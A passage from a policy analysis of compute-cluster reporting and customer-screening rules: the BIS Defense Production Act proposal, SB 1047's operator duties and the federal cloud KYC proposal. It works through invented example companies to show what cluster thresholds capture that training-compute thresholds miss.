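- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

None of the topics mentions computing clusters. The order required owners to report location and total computing power, but the text of BIS's proposed rule includes neither. Both appear only in the preamble, where the agency summarised the order.

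Read strictly, the rule would oblige BIS to ask Lakeshore for the red-team results of models it doesn't have, but not to ask how large its cluster is. The preamble suggests a more sensible division, in which cluster owners had to answer questions about their clusters, and had to answer the model questions only if they were developing such models. BIS could still have asked about clusters in practice, because the topics "may not be limited to" the four listed, and the phrase about national-security concerns is broad enough to cover a question about a cluster's address. But an owner could not have known from the rule what to prepare, and later officials could have dropped the cluster questions from the form without amending the rule.

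One of the model topics is relevant to a hardware company. Lakeshore's customers keep their model weights on its machines, so Lakeshore arguably possesses weights that it doesn't own, and its locks, guards and access controls help protect them. MIRI thought that questions about clusters were relevant to the topics on training and on weights, but still recommended a fifth topic covering the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. That addition alone would have aligned the rule's text with section 4.2(a)(ii).

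The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, raised another objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It supported collecting data on the AI industry but called computing power a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it can be more dangerous than one trained with more. It wanted BIS to base thresholds on what models can do. This objection fits models better than clusters. A cluster has no abilities until someone trains or installs a model on it, so the government could not use a performance threshold to find out who has the hardware. Whether the government needs to know that is a separate question, which BIS answered with the same argument it gave on the law.

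### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises the President to make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This expressly includes gathering information for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. An earlier President delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to BIS.

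BIS normally surveys particular industries at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department and NASA. Most of these surveys cover employment, finances, supply chains and production. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) notes that the proposed AI rule differed from the existing regulations, under which nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to determine for itself that it was covered, notify BIS without being asked, and continue reporting every quarter.

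This difference could support a legal objection that BIS was using a law about military supply to begin overseeing AI before Congress had decided that anyone should. Permanent reporting by a handful of companies looks more like supervision than like a study of an industry, which has an end. Much of what BIS wanted to know, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself, also had little to do with industrial capacity in the ordinary sense. Its press release described the information as vital for ensuring that AI technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds like the language of a safety regulator. The proposal restricted nothing by itself, as Dorsey & Whitney (2024), another law firm, observed, but the information could lead to further regulation.

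In the proposal's preamble, BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, that more capable models could improve all of these products, and that other countries were working to adopt such models. BIS argued that the government therefore had to make sure American defence manufacturers could get suitable models. To decide whether to stimulate development, the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the necessary hardware. BIS included safety questions because, it said, the armed forces could not rely on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable, and the government also had to prepare for adversaries who used such models themselves. It wanted repeated reports because AI was changing quickly, which in its view called for "an ongoing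 assessment of the AI industry".

The wording of section 705 favors BIS on whether it can require repeated reports. Congress mentioned regulations and reports alongside subpoenas, and nothing in the passages that BIS quoted limits the government to asking once. The objection about subject matter is stronger, but it mostly concerns models. BIS needed several steps of argument to treat the results of a biological-weapons test as industrial information. A survey of industrial capacity would ordinarily cover the number, size and location of the country's AI clusters, just as a survey of shipbuilding would cover dry docks. The duty to report clusters therefore had a firmer legal basis than the duty to report on models, even though BIS specified almost nothing about it in the rule.

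### Proposals for a fuller register

Two research organisations wanted BIS to collect much more information. Beyond the inventory of chips and connections, MIRI proposed asking cluster owners about planned expansions, electricity use and contracts with power suppliers, hardware sold in the previous six months and its buyers, how they divide work between training and running models, and how they log users' activity. The question about sales would have closed a gap in BIS's proposal, which required the buyer of a large cluster to report the purchase but did not require the seller to report the sale.

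MIRI also wanted owners to explain how they would shut a cluster down, who could order it, and from where. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting off the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. Besides preparing for accidents, MIRI wanted the government to be able to halt dangerous AI development. These questions would have been the hardest of its cluster questions to justify as a study of industrial capacity, although the government has an obvious interest in whether a site important to defence could survive a fire.

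In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a registry of every large collection of advanced chips in the United States. He kept the order's original definition of a cluster, which required a single data centre and a 100 Gbit/s network. Data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips and their total computing power, chip makers would report large sales, and developers would report which hardware they had used for each training run that the rule covered. These reports could be checked against each other, whereas BIS's proposal relied on a company to notice and report that it was over the threshold, with nothing to compare its statement against. If a chip maker reported selling 60,000 chips to Lakeshore and Lakeshore reported nothing, the discrepancy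 would be visible. Chaudhry also suggested that chips might eventually confirm their own general location, which would provide a check independent of company reports.

Both organisations also wanted information about customers, whereas Section 4.2(a)(ii) had asked owners only about their own hardware. MIRI asked for know-your-customer (KYC) data on clients who bought significant amounts of computing power, including some below the reporting threshold, in case they were splitting their purchases to avoid it. It acknowledged that its question about training and running models would require providers to know what their customers were using the machines for. Chaudhry wanted providers to verify the identity of large domestic customers and obtain a description of what they intended to do.

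## Customer screening in California's SB 1047 and the federal cloud proposal

Others had called for collecting information about a cluster's customers as well as its owner before MIRI and Chaudhry did. In October 2023, the month of the executive order, Egan and Heim published a detailed scheme for KYC checks by compute providers, and Microsoft had called for something similar earlier. California's legislators and the US Commerce Department then each wrote their own screening rules. SB 1047 placed screening duties on operators of clusters of at least 10^20 OP/s. The Commerce Department's proposal covered American cloud companies with foreign customers, whatever the size of their clusters.

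### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim addressed a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips over the internet, and no rule required American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such remote access from China. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to reduce American cloud companies' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. They preferred to screen customers first and then restrict particular ones.

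In their view, a government can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. Nobody can recall an exported chip or see what the buyer does with it, but a provider that rents out chips knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. Screening would also show officials which companies were working on the most capable models. If the government later adopted safety rules for developers, providers could check compliance before a large training run began.

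Their threshold was a total number of operations per customer, so the size of the provider's cluster mattered only because it had to be large enough for a customer to reach that total. They had started from GPT-4 in setting the threshold and cited an estimate that it cost $50 million to train, so any customer above the threshold could afford some administrative costs. They wanted officials to review the threshold regularly, lowering it as developers learned to do more with fewer operations and raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

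A total builds up only as the customer works, which is a drawback when it triggers checks that should happen in advance. Egan and Heim thought this would rarely matter. Customers who need thousands of chips usually negotiate with a sales team beforehand, so the provider learns the size of the project before it starts. For everyone else, the provider would keep a running total, send warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim predicted that nearly all customers would use either far less or far more than the threshold, but offered no usage data. They also conceded that developers run many experiments before the final training run and may use two to four times as many operations overall as the finished model needed. Some customers would therefore cross the threshold without training any model above it.

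Besides taking a name and a description of the project, providers would identify everyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, and record each person's nationality, date of birth and home address. They would also watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer who claimed only to run finished models. But they would report a customer to the government only if it matched an official high-risk profile. Possible warning signs included being on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions), unclear funding, connections from a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than the leading models of the day had needed. Providers would keep their other records in case investigators needed them.

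### California's two-step trigger

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed in late August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Section 22604 of the final text would have required companies operating a computing cluster, as the bill defined one, to screen customers who used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices.

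Lakeshore Compute, the invented company with 60,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, can illustrate this if its site is moved from Ohio to California. Its capacity is 1.5 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, so it operates a computing cluster. An equally invented developer, Marlow Labs, wants to rent 20,000 of the chips for 90 days at $3 per chip per hour. Assuming one-third utilisation, the sums are:

- rented capacity: 20,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 OP/s
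- operations in 90 days: 5 × 10^19 × 1/3 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = about 1.3 × 10^26
- cost: 20,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $3 = about $130 million

Marlow has enough for a covered model on both counts, so Lakeshore must screen it. Marlow rents only half the capacity named in the bill, but the threshold applies to Lakeshore's whole cluster. If Marlow rented the same number of chips from an operator that had no others, that operator would be below the 10^20 threshold and would not have to screen Marlow, although Marlow could train the same model in the same time.

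The cost condition would have weakened the screening as computing became cheaper. At $2 per chip per hour, Marlow's contract costs about $86 million. Marlow could still perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but the resulting model would no longer be covered, and Lakeshore would have no duty to screen Marlow. As prices fell, a customer would need more computing to produce a covered model, while the operator's threshold would stay at 10^20 OP/s.

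Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on additional data, complicates the second condition. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. With a 30-day contract, Marlow could perform 4.3 × 10^25 operations for $43 million, which is too little for a new covered model but enough for a fine-tuned one. Lakeshore's duty to screen Marlow therefore depends on whether "train" in section 22604 includes fine-tuning. It probably does, because the bill's definition of a developer describes fine-tuning on this scale as a form of initial training. Screening would then begin at a tenth of the cost and less than a third of the operations required for a new covered model.

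The bill also set no period over which to count a customer's use. A firm that rented 1,000 Blackwell chips continuously at the same price would meet both tests after a little under four years, without ever resembling a frontier developer. Egan and Heim's scheme had a running total for such cases. Section 22604 did not mention one, and its duty to collect information from a "prospective customer" depended on what a customer "utilizes". The practical solution would have been to screen customers at signing if their contracts were large enough to meet the tests, and to keep a running count for the rest.

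### What the operator had to do

Lakeshore would have needed written policies and procedures for six tasks. The first was to record Marlow's identity, its business purpose for using the cluster, its means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone number used to verify that identity. The payment details included bank, card and account numbers and any virtual-currency wallet. The drafters evidently borrowed this list, since Executive Order 14110 has nearly the same one for foreigners who buy American cloud services through resellers. The list suits a stranger who opens an account online with a credit card, but it adds little for a customer spending $130 million, whose bank Lakeshore would know anyway.

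The list leaves out the owners, directors and company registration that Egan and Heim wanted, and the bill did not require Lakeshore to check Marlow against any government list. A shell company with a bank account and a working telephone might have met the requirements as written. The Legislature was more careful about personal data than Egan and Heim were. The bill let an operator avoid collecting information about individuals that it would not otherwise hold, for instance by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an employee's.

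Lakeshore then had to assess whether Marlow intended to train a covered model. The bill set no standard for this assessment. Operators had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but a question on a form might have been enough. If Marlow answered yes, Lakeshore did not have to refuse the contract, notify the state or ask whether Marlow had written the safety plan the bill required of developers.

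The answer could still have been useful to the Attorney General, who was to enforce the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to publish a redacted safety plan and send the Attorney General a copy. If Lakeshore's files showed that Marlow was training such a model and no plan had arrived, the Attorney General would have had an obvious reason to investigate. However, the Attorney General would have had to know to ask Lakeshore, because the bill did not require operators to report anything unprompted.

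If Marlow repeatedly used enough computing power to train a covered model, Lakeshore would have had to validate the information it first collected and reassess Marlow's intentions before each use. The bill did not expressly require Lakeshore to validate the customer's details at any other point, so a developer planning a single large training run would have faced the lightest scrutiny. The bill also did not define what counted as a separate "utilization". If Marlow extended its contract from 90 days to 180 without a break, Lakeshore could have argued that this was all one use.

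The operator also had to keep the IP addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the machines, with the date and time of each connection. These logs would show whether someone in another country was using Marlow's account. They would be large, since many engineers and automated programs connect to a cluster during a training run.

For seven years, Lakeshore had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" and give them to the Attorney General on request. Two contemporary summaries interpret this requirement differently. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the Act (2024), which describes an earlier version with the same wording on this point, treated customer information and access logs as records the state could request. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that customer records did not have to go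 to the Attorney General. The committee's reading would have let the state assemble a list of the largest users of AI computing in California, while the summary's would have let it check only that operators were following their own procedures. The phrase "records of actions taken" fits the narrower reading slightly better, but "appropriate" leaves room for either, and a court would probably have had to decide.

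Finally, Lakeshore had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that Marlow was using to train or operate its models. This duty went further than the screening because it also covered finished models that Marlow ran for the public. Section 22604 required only the ability to shut down, and didn't specify when an operator should do so or who could order it. Under the bill, developers had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as hospitals or power networks, but operators did not. Lakeshore needed such an instruction more, because it would have known less than Marlow about who depended on the model.

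Penalties for operators were small. A first violation of section 22604 carried a penalty of up to $50,000 and a later one up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction and damages. Marlow would pay Lakeshore $60,000 for each hour of its contract, so the maximum first fine equals about 50 minutes of rent. Egan and Heim had recommended penalties large enough to matter because of the banks' early non-compliance, and $50,000 by itself does not meet that test. Operators would probably have complied anyway, since the duties cost little to meet and a cloud company selling to large firms would not want the state to sue it.

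### From intent to deploy to intent to train

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) of the March text already described the bill as covering companies that provide the computing power for powerful models. The table compares the final text with the California Legislature's earlier texts of 8 April, 5 June and 3 July. The 8 April text still carried the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

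| | 8 April | 5 June | 3 July | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's use must suffice for | A model above 10^26 operations, or one of similar performance | A model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, or fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| Operator assesses intent to | Deploy a covered model | Deploy | Train | Train |
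| Renewed checks | Every year | Every year | Before each repeated use | Before each repeated use |
| Shutdown ability | "in the event of an emergency" | "in the event of an emergency" | For any resources running the customer's models | For any resources running the customer's models |
| Records go on request to | New state AI office or Attorney General | New state AI office or Attorney General | New state AI office or Attorney General | Attorney General |
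| Public price list | Required | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Highest penalty, first violation | 10% of the model's development cost, without labour | 10% of the cost of its training compute | 10% of the cost of its training compute | $50,000 |

In early versions of the bill, the duty began when a customer used enough computing power to *train* a covered model, but the operator then had to assess whether the customer intended to *deploy* one, meaning to put it into use. If Marlow planned to train a model on Lakeshore's machines and then move it to its own servers, it could truthfully say that it would not deploy anything on Lakeshore's cluster, and Lakeshore would record nothing about the training run. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments for its hearing on 18 June under which the operator would ask about training instead, and the July text included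 the change. Operators would then ask before the model existed, when the state could still check whether the developer had a safety plan.

Under the amendment, however, a customer who had trained a covered model elsewhere, or stolen one, could rent Lakeshore's chips to run it and truthfully deny any intention to train. Lakeshore would still have to collect the details of a customer who rented enough capacity, and be able to shut that customer down, but it would no longer have to ask about the most important fact, which is whether the customer planned to deploy a covered model. A question covering both training and deployment would have avoided this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the August version, still uses the older wording and refers to customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model.

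Replacing yearly checks with a check before each repeated use would mean more checks for a developer who came back every few months for a new training run. A developer with an uninterrupted five-year lease might face only one, whereas the April text would have required validation every year.

The price-list requirement had little to do with catastrophic risk. The April, June and July texts required operators to publish uniform prices for access to their clusters and barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct. Operators could still offer discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. The requirement had no customer threshold, so it would have affected every client of a large cluster, even those renting a few chips. A cloud company that normally negotiates its largest contracts in private would have found it far more intrusive than the KYC duties. The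 Legislature removed the requirement in August, and the final text has no section 22605.

The August amendments also replaced the proportional penalty for operators with one of up to $50,000 for a first breach. Under the July text, a first breach by Lakeshore could have cost it up to a tenth of the price of the computing power used to train Marlow's model, or about $13 million. An operator whose breach caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety might still have faced a proportional penalty, because the Legislature did not expressly limit that provision to developers.

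### The federal proposal for foreign customers

Federal interest in screening cloud customers predates the AI order. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to stop foreign hackers from launching attacks from rented American servers. It directed the Commerce Department to require American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out basic computing resources such as processing and storage, to verify and record the identity of foreigners who opened accounts. Two years later, the Biden administration committed in its National Cybersecurity Strategy to carrying out Trump's order. Egan and Heim saw a chance to combine this requirement with their own scheme, so that all cloud customers would get light identity checks and those above the compute threshold would get full due diligence.

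Executive Order 14110 added AI to the plan. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) concerned identity checks by foreign resellers of American cloud services. The resulting proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 29 January and was based on both this order and the earlier one.

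The federal proposal would have required cloud providers to run a customer identification programme for foreign users and to report to the Commerce Department when one of them trained a model of the kind described in section 4.2(c). The identification duty did not depend on how much computing power the customer used. A student in Oslo renting one small server would have had to prove who she was, while Marlow Labs, an American company spending $130 million, would have faced no federal check. SB 1047 would have required a check on Marlow but not on the student. If Marlow had been Norwegian, its provider would also have had to report to the federal government without being asked, whereas under SB 1047 the California Attorney General would have had to request the information.

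The proposal had no cluster threshold, unlike the order's interim test for these reports, which the Secretary of Commerce was free to replace. Under the interim test, a foreign developer could have avoided a report by using a cluster slightly below the threshold and training for longer. Omitting the threshold would have closed that loophole, but it would also have removed a condition that providers could check easily. A cloud company usually cannot tell whether a customer's model would be good at finding weaknesses in software, so without any numerical conditions, each provider would have had to guess which training runs to report.

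### Objections and replies

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington digital rights group, objected that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law meant to protect information that people entrust to communications and computing companies. The Act covers businesses that offer computer storage or processing to the public, as cloud providers do. They may not knowingly give the government a customer's records except in circumstances the Act lists. Officials who want those records ordinarily need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the kind of information. A standing duty to report a customer's name and training run would bypass that process.

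Egan and Heim responded to privacy concerns in general by arguing that a provider could do everything their scheme required using its billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. This answers the worry that cloud companies would spy on their customers' work, but not CDT's objection. The Stored Communications Act protects records about a customer, such as a bill for 20,000 chips, as well as the content that the customer stores.

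A better reply is that the Act allows a provider to disclose records if the customer lawfully consents, so a cloud company could make consent to the reports a condition of its contract. It is doubtful how far this would work, because a customer who must agree because a regulation leaves no alternative has not consented in the ordinary sense. A court might also decide that the government cannot use a regulation to get records for which Congress requires legal process.

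The conflict mainly affects the reporting duty. If a rule only required providers to identify customers and keep the records, officials would need a subpoena or another legal process to get those records, which is how the Act is supposed to work. SB 1047 was closer to that model, especially if it is read as leaving customer records with the operator. On the broader reading, the Attorney General could have requested the records without a court's involvement, and the Act would have been an obstacle because it also binds state governments. By its own terms, the bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it.

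Screening only foreigners also raised a practical objection. A provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them, so a rule written for foreign users would in practice impose some form of identity check on Americans too. Egan and Heim could expect their scheme to be cheap because it reached so few customers, but that reasoning does not apply to an identification programme without a minimum size.

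The commercial objection was that foreign customers who valued privacy would move to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim acknowledged this as a long-term risk of any scheme that the United States adopted alone, but thought that customers had few alternatives for the time being. They cited estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they considered enough for a large AI training run, and American technology companies owned most of them. For the longer term, they proposed an international body to set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. The lack of alternatives is a stronger argument for screening the largest AI customers than for screening everyone, because someone renting a single server has far more choice of supplier than someone who needs 20,000 of the newest chips.

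The Commerce Department would normally respond to these comments when it issued a final rule. In February 2026, an online tracker that links Federal Register proposals to their final versions listed no final rule for this proposal, but the tracker may be incomplete and would not necessarily show a withdrawal. The proposal was most likely still unfinished in late 2026, though it is uncertain whether the department had formally withdrawn it.

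In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which ended the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs. The customer identification programme was based on his own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could still finish it without the AI provisions. The customer checks in force since November 2026 come from a separate rule under export-control law.

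## What a cluster trigger catches that a model trigger misses

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both set a threshold on cluster capacity as well as one on training compute. The capacity threshold was useful only if it gave officials information that developers' reports would not, which it would have done in several situations. But the order required owners to report only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, and in most of these situations officials would also have needed to know who was using the machines and for what.

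### Capacity before a training run

A large cluster can be ready before anyone has decided what to train on it. Lakeshore Compute, the invented chip-rental company in Ohio, would have reported its planned cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s to BIS in April, five months before the chips arrived. Suppose its customer Marlow Labs decides in October to train a model with 10^26 operations, which would take the cluster about 29 days at one-third utilisation. BIS would have known since April that somebody in Ohio would soon be able to train a model of that size.

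The benefit shrinks if Marlow planned the run long in advance. The model trigger in the BIS proposal also covered training planned within six months, so Marlow's notice could have arrived in the same quarter as Lakeshore's. The cluster trigger gives earlier warning mainly when the hardware comes first and the training plan later. Leading developers do buy capacity well in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The BIS proposal's six-month horizon would have covered training on that capacity only after at least half of that time had passed.

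From Lakeshore's three facts, officials could have calculated a ceiling on the size of model that could be trained there in a given time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a system of a given size. At one-third utilisation, Lakeshore's 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s would need about 290 days for a run of 10^27 operations, so an official worried about a model of that size appearing within six months could rule the site out. Those facts would not have ruled out a model of 10^26 operations, which Lakeshore's customers could train twelve times a year.

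If Marlow ignores its own duty and trains its model without reporting, the government has Lakeshore's name and address from the cluster report but no mention of Marlow. Officials would then know to ask Lakeshore who rented the chips, and could subpoena its invoices under section 705 of the Defense Production Act to find out. The cluster report is less useful for the biggest providers, because everyone knows who they are. Sastry and colleagues note that a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and rent most of this capacity to customers. They conclude that location and ownership "can only tell a regulator so much" about use, and recommend adding customer checks and reports of large-scale use.

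A developer that owns its machines would have to file both reports, and a company willing to hide a training run might hide the cluster too. Hiding a cluster is harder because the chip maker, the builder and the electricity supplier all know about it. But none of them had a duty to tell BIS, so the government would have had to seek out the information itself.

The cluster duty would have added the most information about owners other than the well-known AI laboratories. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and finds that most of the total is outside the leading laboratories. A list of frontier developers would leave out whoever holds that computing.

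### Computation outside the training total

Companies use large clusters for much more than the training runs that a model trigger measures. They run finished models for customers and their own staff. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to score better on the tasks it attempts, and have models write synthetic data for other models to learn from. Whether reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation count towards a training total depends on the law. The executive order did not specify, while a recital of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

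Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. Research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. They also thought it impractical to re-measure every fine-tuned version. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, so a threshold that leaves them out can badly understate what a model can do.

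Their advice assumed that the later stages of training would stay small, and OpenAI's development since then makes that assumption less safe. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation than the run for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up the later stages. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's hardware grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. At 16 bits without sparsity, the 2025 hardware provides about 1.7 × 10^21 OP/s, or seventeen times the order's cluster threshold, although OpenAI spreads it over many sites. A government that tracked only final training runs would have seen a decrease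 while the company's capacity more than quadrupled.

The table shows roughly how spending on computing is divided, based on the available accounts. The first three rows, for OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2025, are Epoch AI's estimates, which draw on press reports. The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's prospectus.

| Company and period | Training, research and related use | Serving customers |
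|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | at most $2.4 billion (27%) |

The remaining 7% in the last row is an upper estimate of what Anthropic spent on free access to Claude, its AI model. The figures show no steady shift towards serving customers. At Anthropic, the share spent on serving customers was as high as 44% in the first half of 2025 and fell to at most 27% a year later, while its total computing bill nearly quadrupled. Anthropic says customer demand exceeded its computing capacity, so the lower share may partly reflect a shortage.

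The middle column is also much broader than training compute in the legal sense. It includes experiments, failed attempts and, at Anthropic, the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. So a model trigger that counts only the final run covers a small part of these companies' computing. A cluster trigger covers all the hardware if each site is large enough.

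But a report of total computing power does not show how that power is used. If Lakeshore has 60,000 Blackwell chips, they perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year at one-third utilisation, and one training run at the 10^26 threshold uses 6% of that. The other 94% might go to chatbots, experiments or fifteen more training runs of the same size. Under the order, Lakeshore's report would have been the same in each case.

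An owner could be asked for the split, as MIRI proposed, but the categories would need defining. For example, the rules would have to specify whether an Anthropic engineer who uses Claude to write training software is doing research or running a finished model. Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the division, so Tom's Hardware gives its figures as minimums and maximums. Providers who rent out machines have some technical evidence of how they are used. Sastry and colleagues mention that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters usually read their data from local storage. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it would for a customer, but without internet traffic.

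### Many small models and private use

Suppose Marlow trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. None reaches the order's model threshold, although together they use nine times that amount. Training each model takes about three weeks on Lakeshore's 60,000 chips, and training all ten takes seven months. Lakeshore would report its cluster, but the government would learn nothing about the ten models.

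It isn't clear that missing ten models at nine-tenths of the threshold is a loss. If ability depends on the computation spent on one model, as supporters of model thresholds believe, each of the ten is somewhat weaker than the smallest covered model, and the government has already decided not to examine such models. The case is more troubling if the models build on each other, for instance when one generates training data for the next. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to regulate AI while it is in use, lists several known ways to stay under a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller one. Counting the operations used to train every ancestor of a model would close this gap more directly than counting chips.

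A company may also train a powerful model, keep it private and run it on a large scale for its own work. The order's model trigger covered the training whether or not the company released the model, so the cluster trigger adds coverage only of the later use. Sastry and colleagues argue that such use can be riskier than a public release, because an internal model may have access to the company's private code and its own weights.

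Capacity indicates how widely a company could use a model. If one working copy needs a server with eight H100s, a cluster at the order's threshold, which is about 101,000 of these chips at 16-bit precision, could hold about 12,600 copies. A company that reported one finished model and a small cluster could not run that many. But the report again gives only a maximum, and it would not show whether the machines hold thousands of copies of an unreleased model or a public chatbot. To learn that, officials would have to ask the company that runs the models, and a duty to report on internal use could apply to that company directly, without a cluster threshold.

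### Slow runs, foreign models and cheap copies

A model trigger is better at catching a developer who trains for longer on fewer machines. A cluster of 10^19 OP/s, a tenth of the order's capacity threshold, completes 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full use, or 347 days at one-third utilisation. At 16 bits, it needs about 10,000 H100s, 4,000 Blackwell chips or 2,500 Rubin chips. The developer would have to report the run even though the owner would not have to report the cluster.

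Few companies competing for the market would accept a year-long run. MIRI estimates that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival starting afresh at the end of the run could match the model with less than 40% of the operations. A group that wanted one dangerous ability and didn't care about the competition might accept the delay. An owner can also avoid the cluster duty with a much shorter delay by staying slightly below the threshold, since a cluster with 90% of the threshold capacity needs 39 days instead of 35 for the same computation. A developer who keeps a model at 90% of the training threshold also gives up little, so both triggers are weak against someone willing to stay just below them.

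Whether a duty covers foreign models depends on how the legislature writes it. If a Singaporean company trains a model in Singapore and sells access to it in the United States, an American duty on cluster owners will not ordinarily reach its machines. The model trigger in the BIS proposal would also have missed the company, because BIS limited both duties to U.S. persons. But a model duty can apply to models sold domestically, wherever they were trained, as the EU AI Act does for companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. A cluster duty has no such link to a foreign developer unless the developer rents its chips from a domestic provider.

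Fine-tuned copies of strong models mostly escape the cluster trigger, and many escape the model trigger too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% is 10^24, which about 1,000 H100s can perform in five weeks at one-third utilisation. A model trigger covers the fine-tuned model if the law adds the original training to the fine-tuning, since the total is still above 10^26. If the law counts only the fine-tuning, it needs a separate and much lower threshold. SB 1047 set one at 3 × 10^25 operations, thirty times the amount in this example.

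In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with less than the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act. Fenwick doubts that this would be a reliable way around the Act, because regulators can also classify a model by other evidence, including benchmarks, whatever its training compute. The European approach to synthetic data might also bring the student under the Act, since the teacher's answers are arguably synthetic data and the computation used to produce them would then count towards the student's total. Whether or not the Act covers it, the student can be trained on a cluster far too small to report.

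### Recommender systems and supercomputers

Some owners would have had to report clusters that have little to do with the risks behind the order. A social network, for example, might own 150,000 H100s and use them to predict which videos and advertisements each user will like. These recommender systems are AI, and companies train them on the same chips as other AI models, so the phrase "for training AI" in the order does not exclude them. The network's capacity at 16 bits would be about 1.5 × 10^20 OP/s, well over the threshold. Training each model could take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a model trigger would not cover them. The order had no exemption for recommender systems, though BIS included one in its 2026 export rule.

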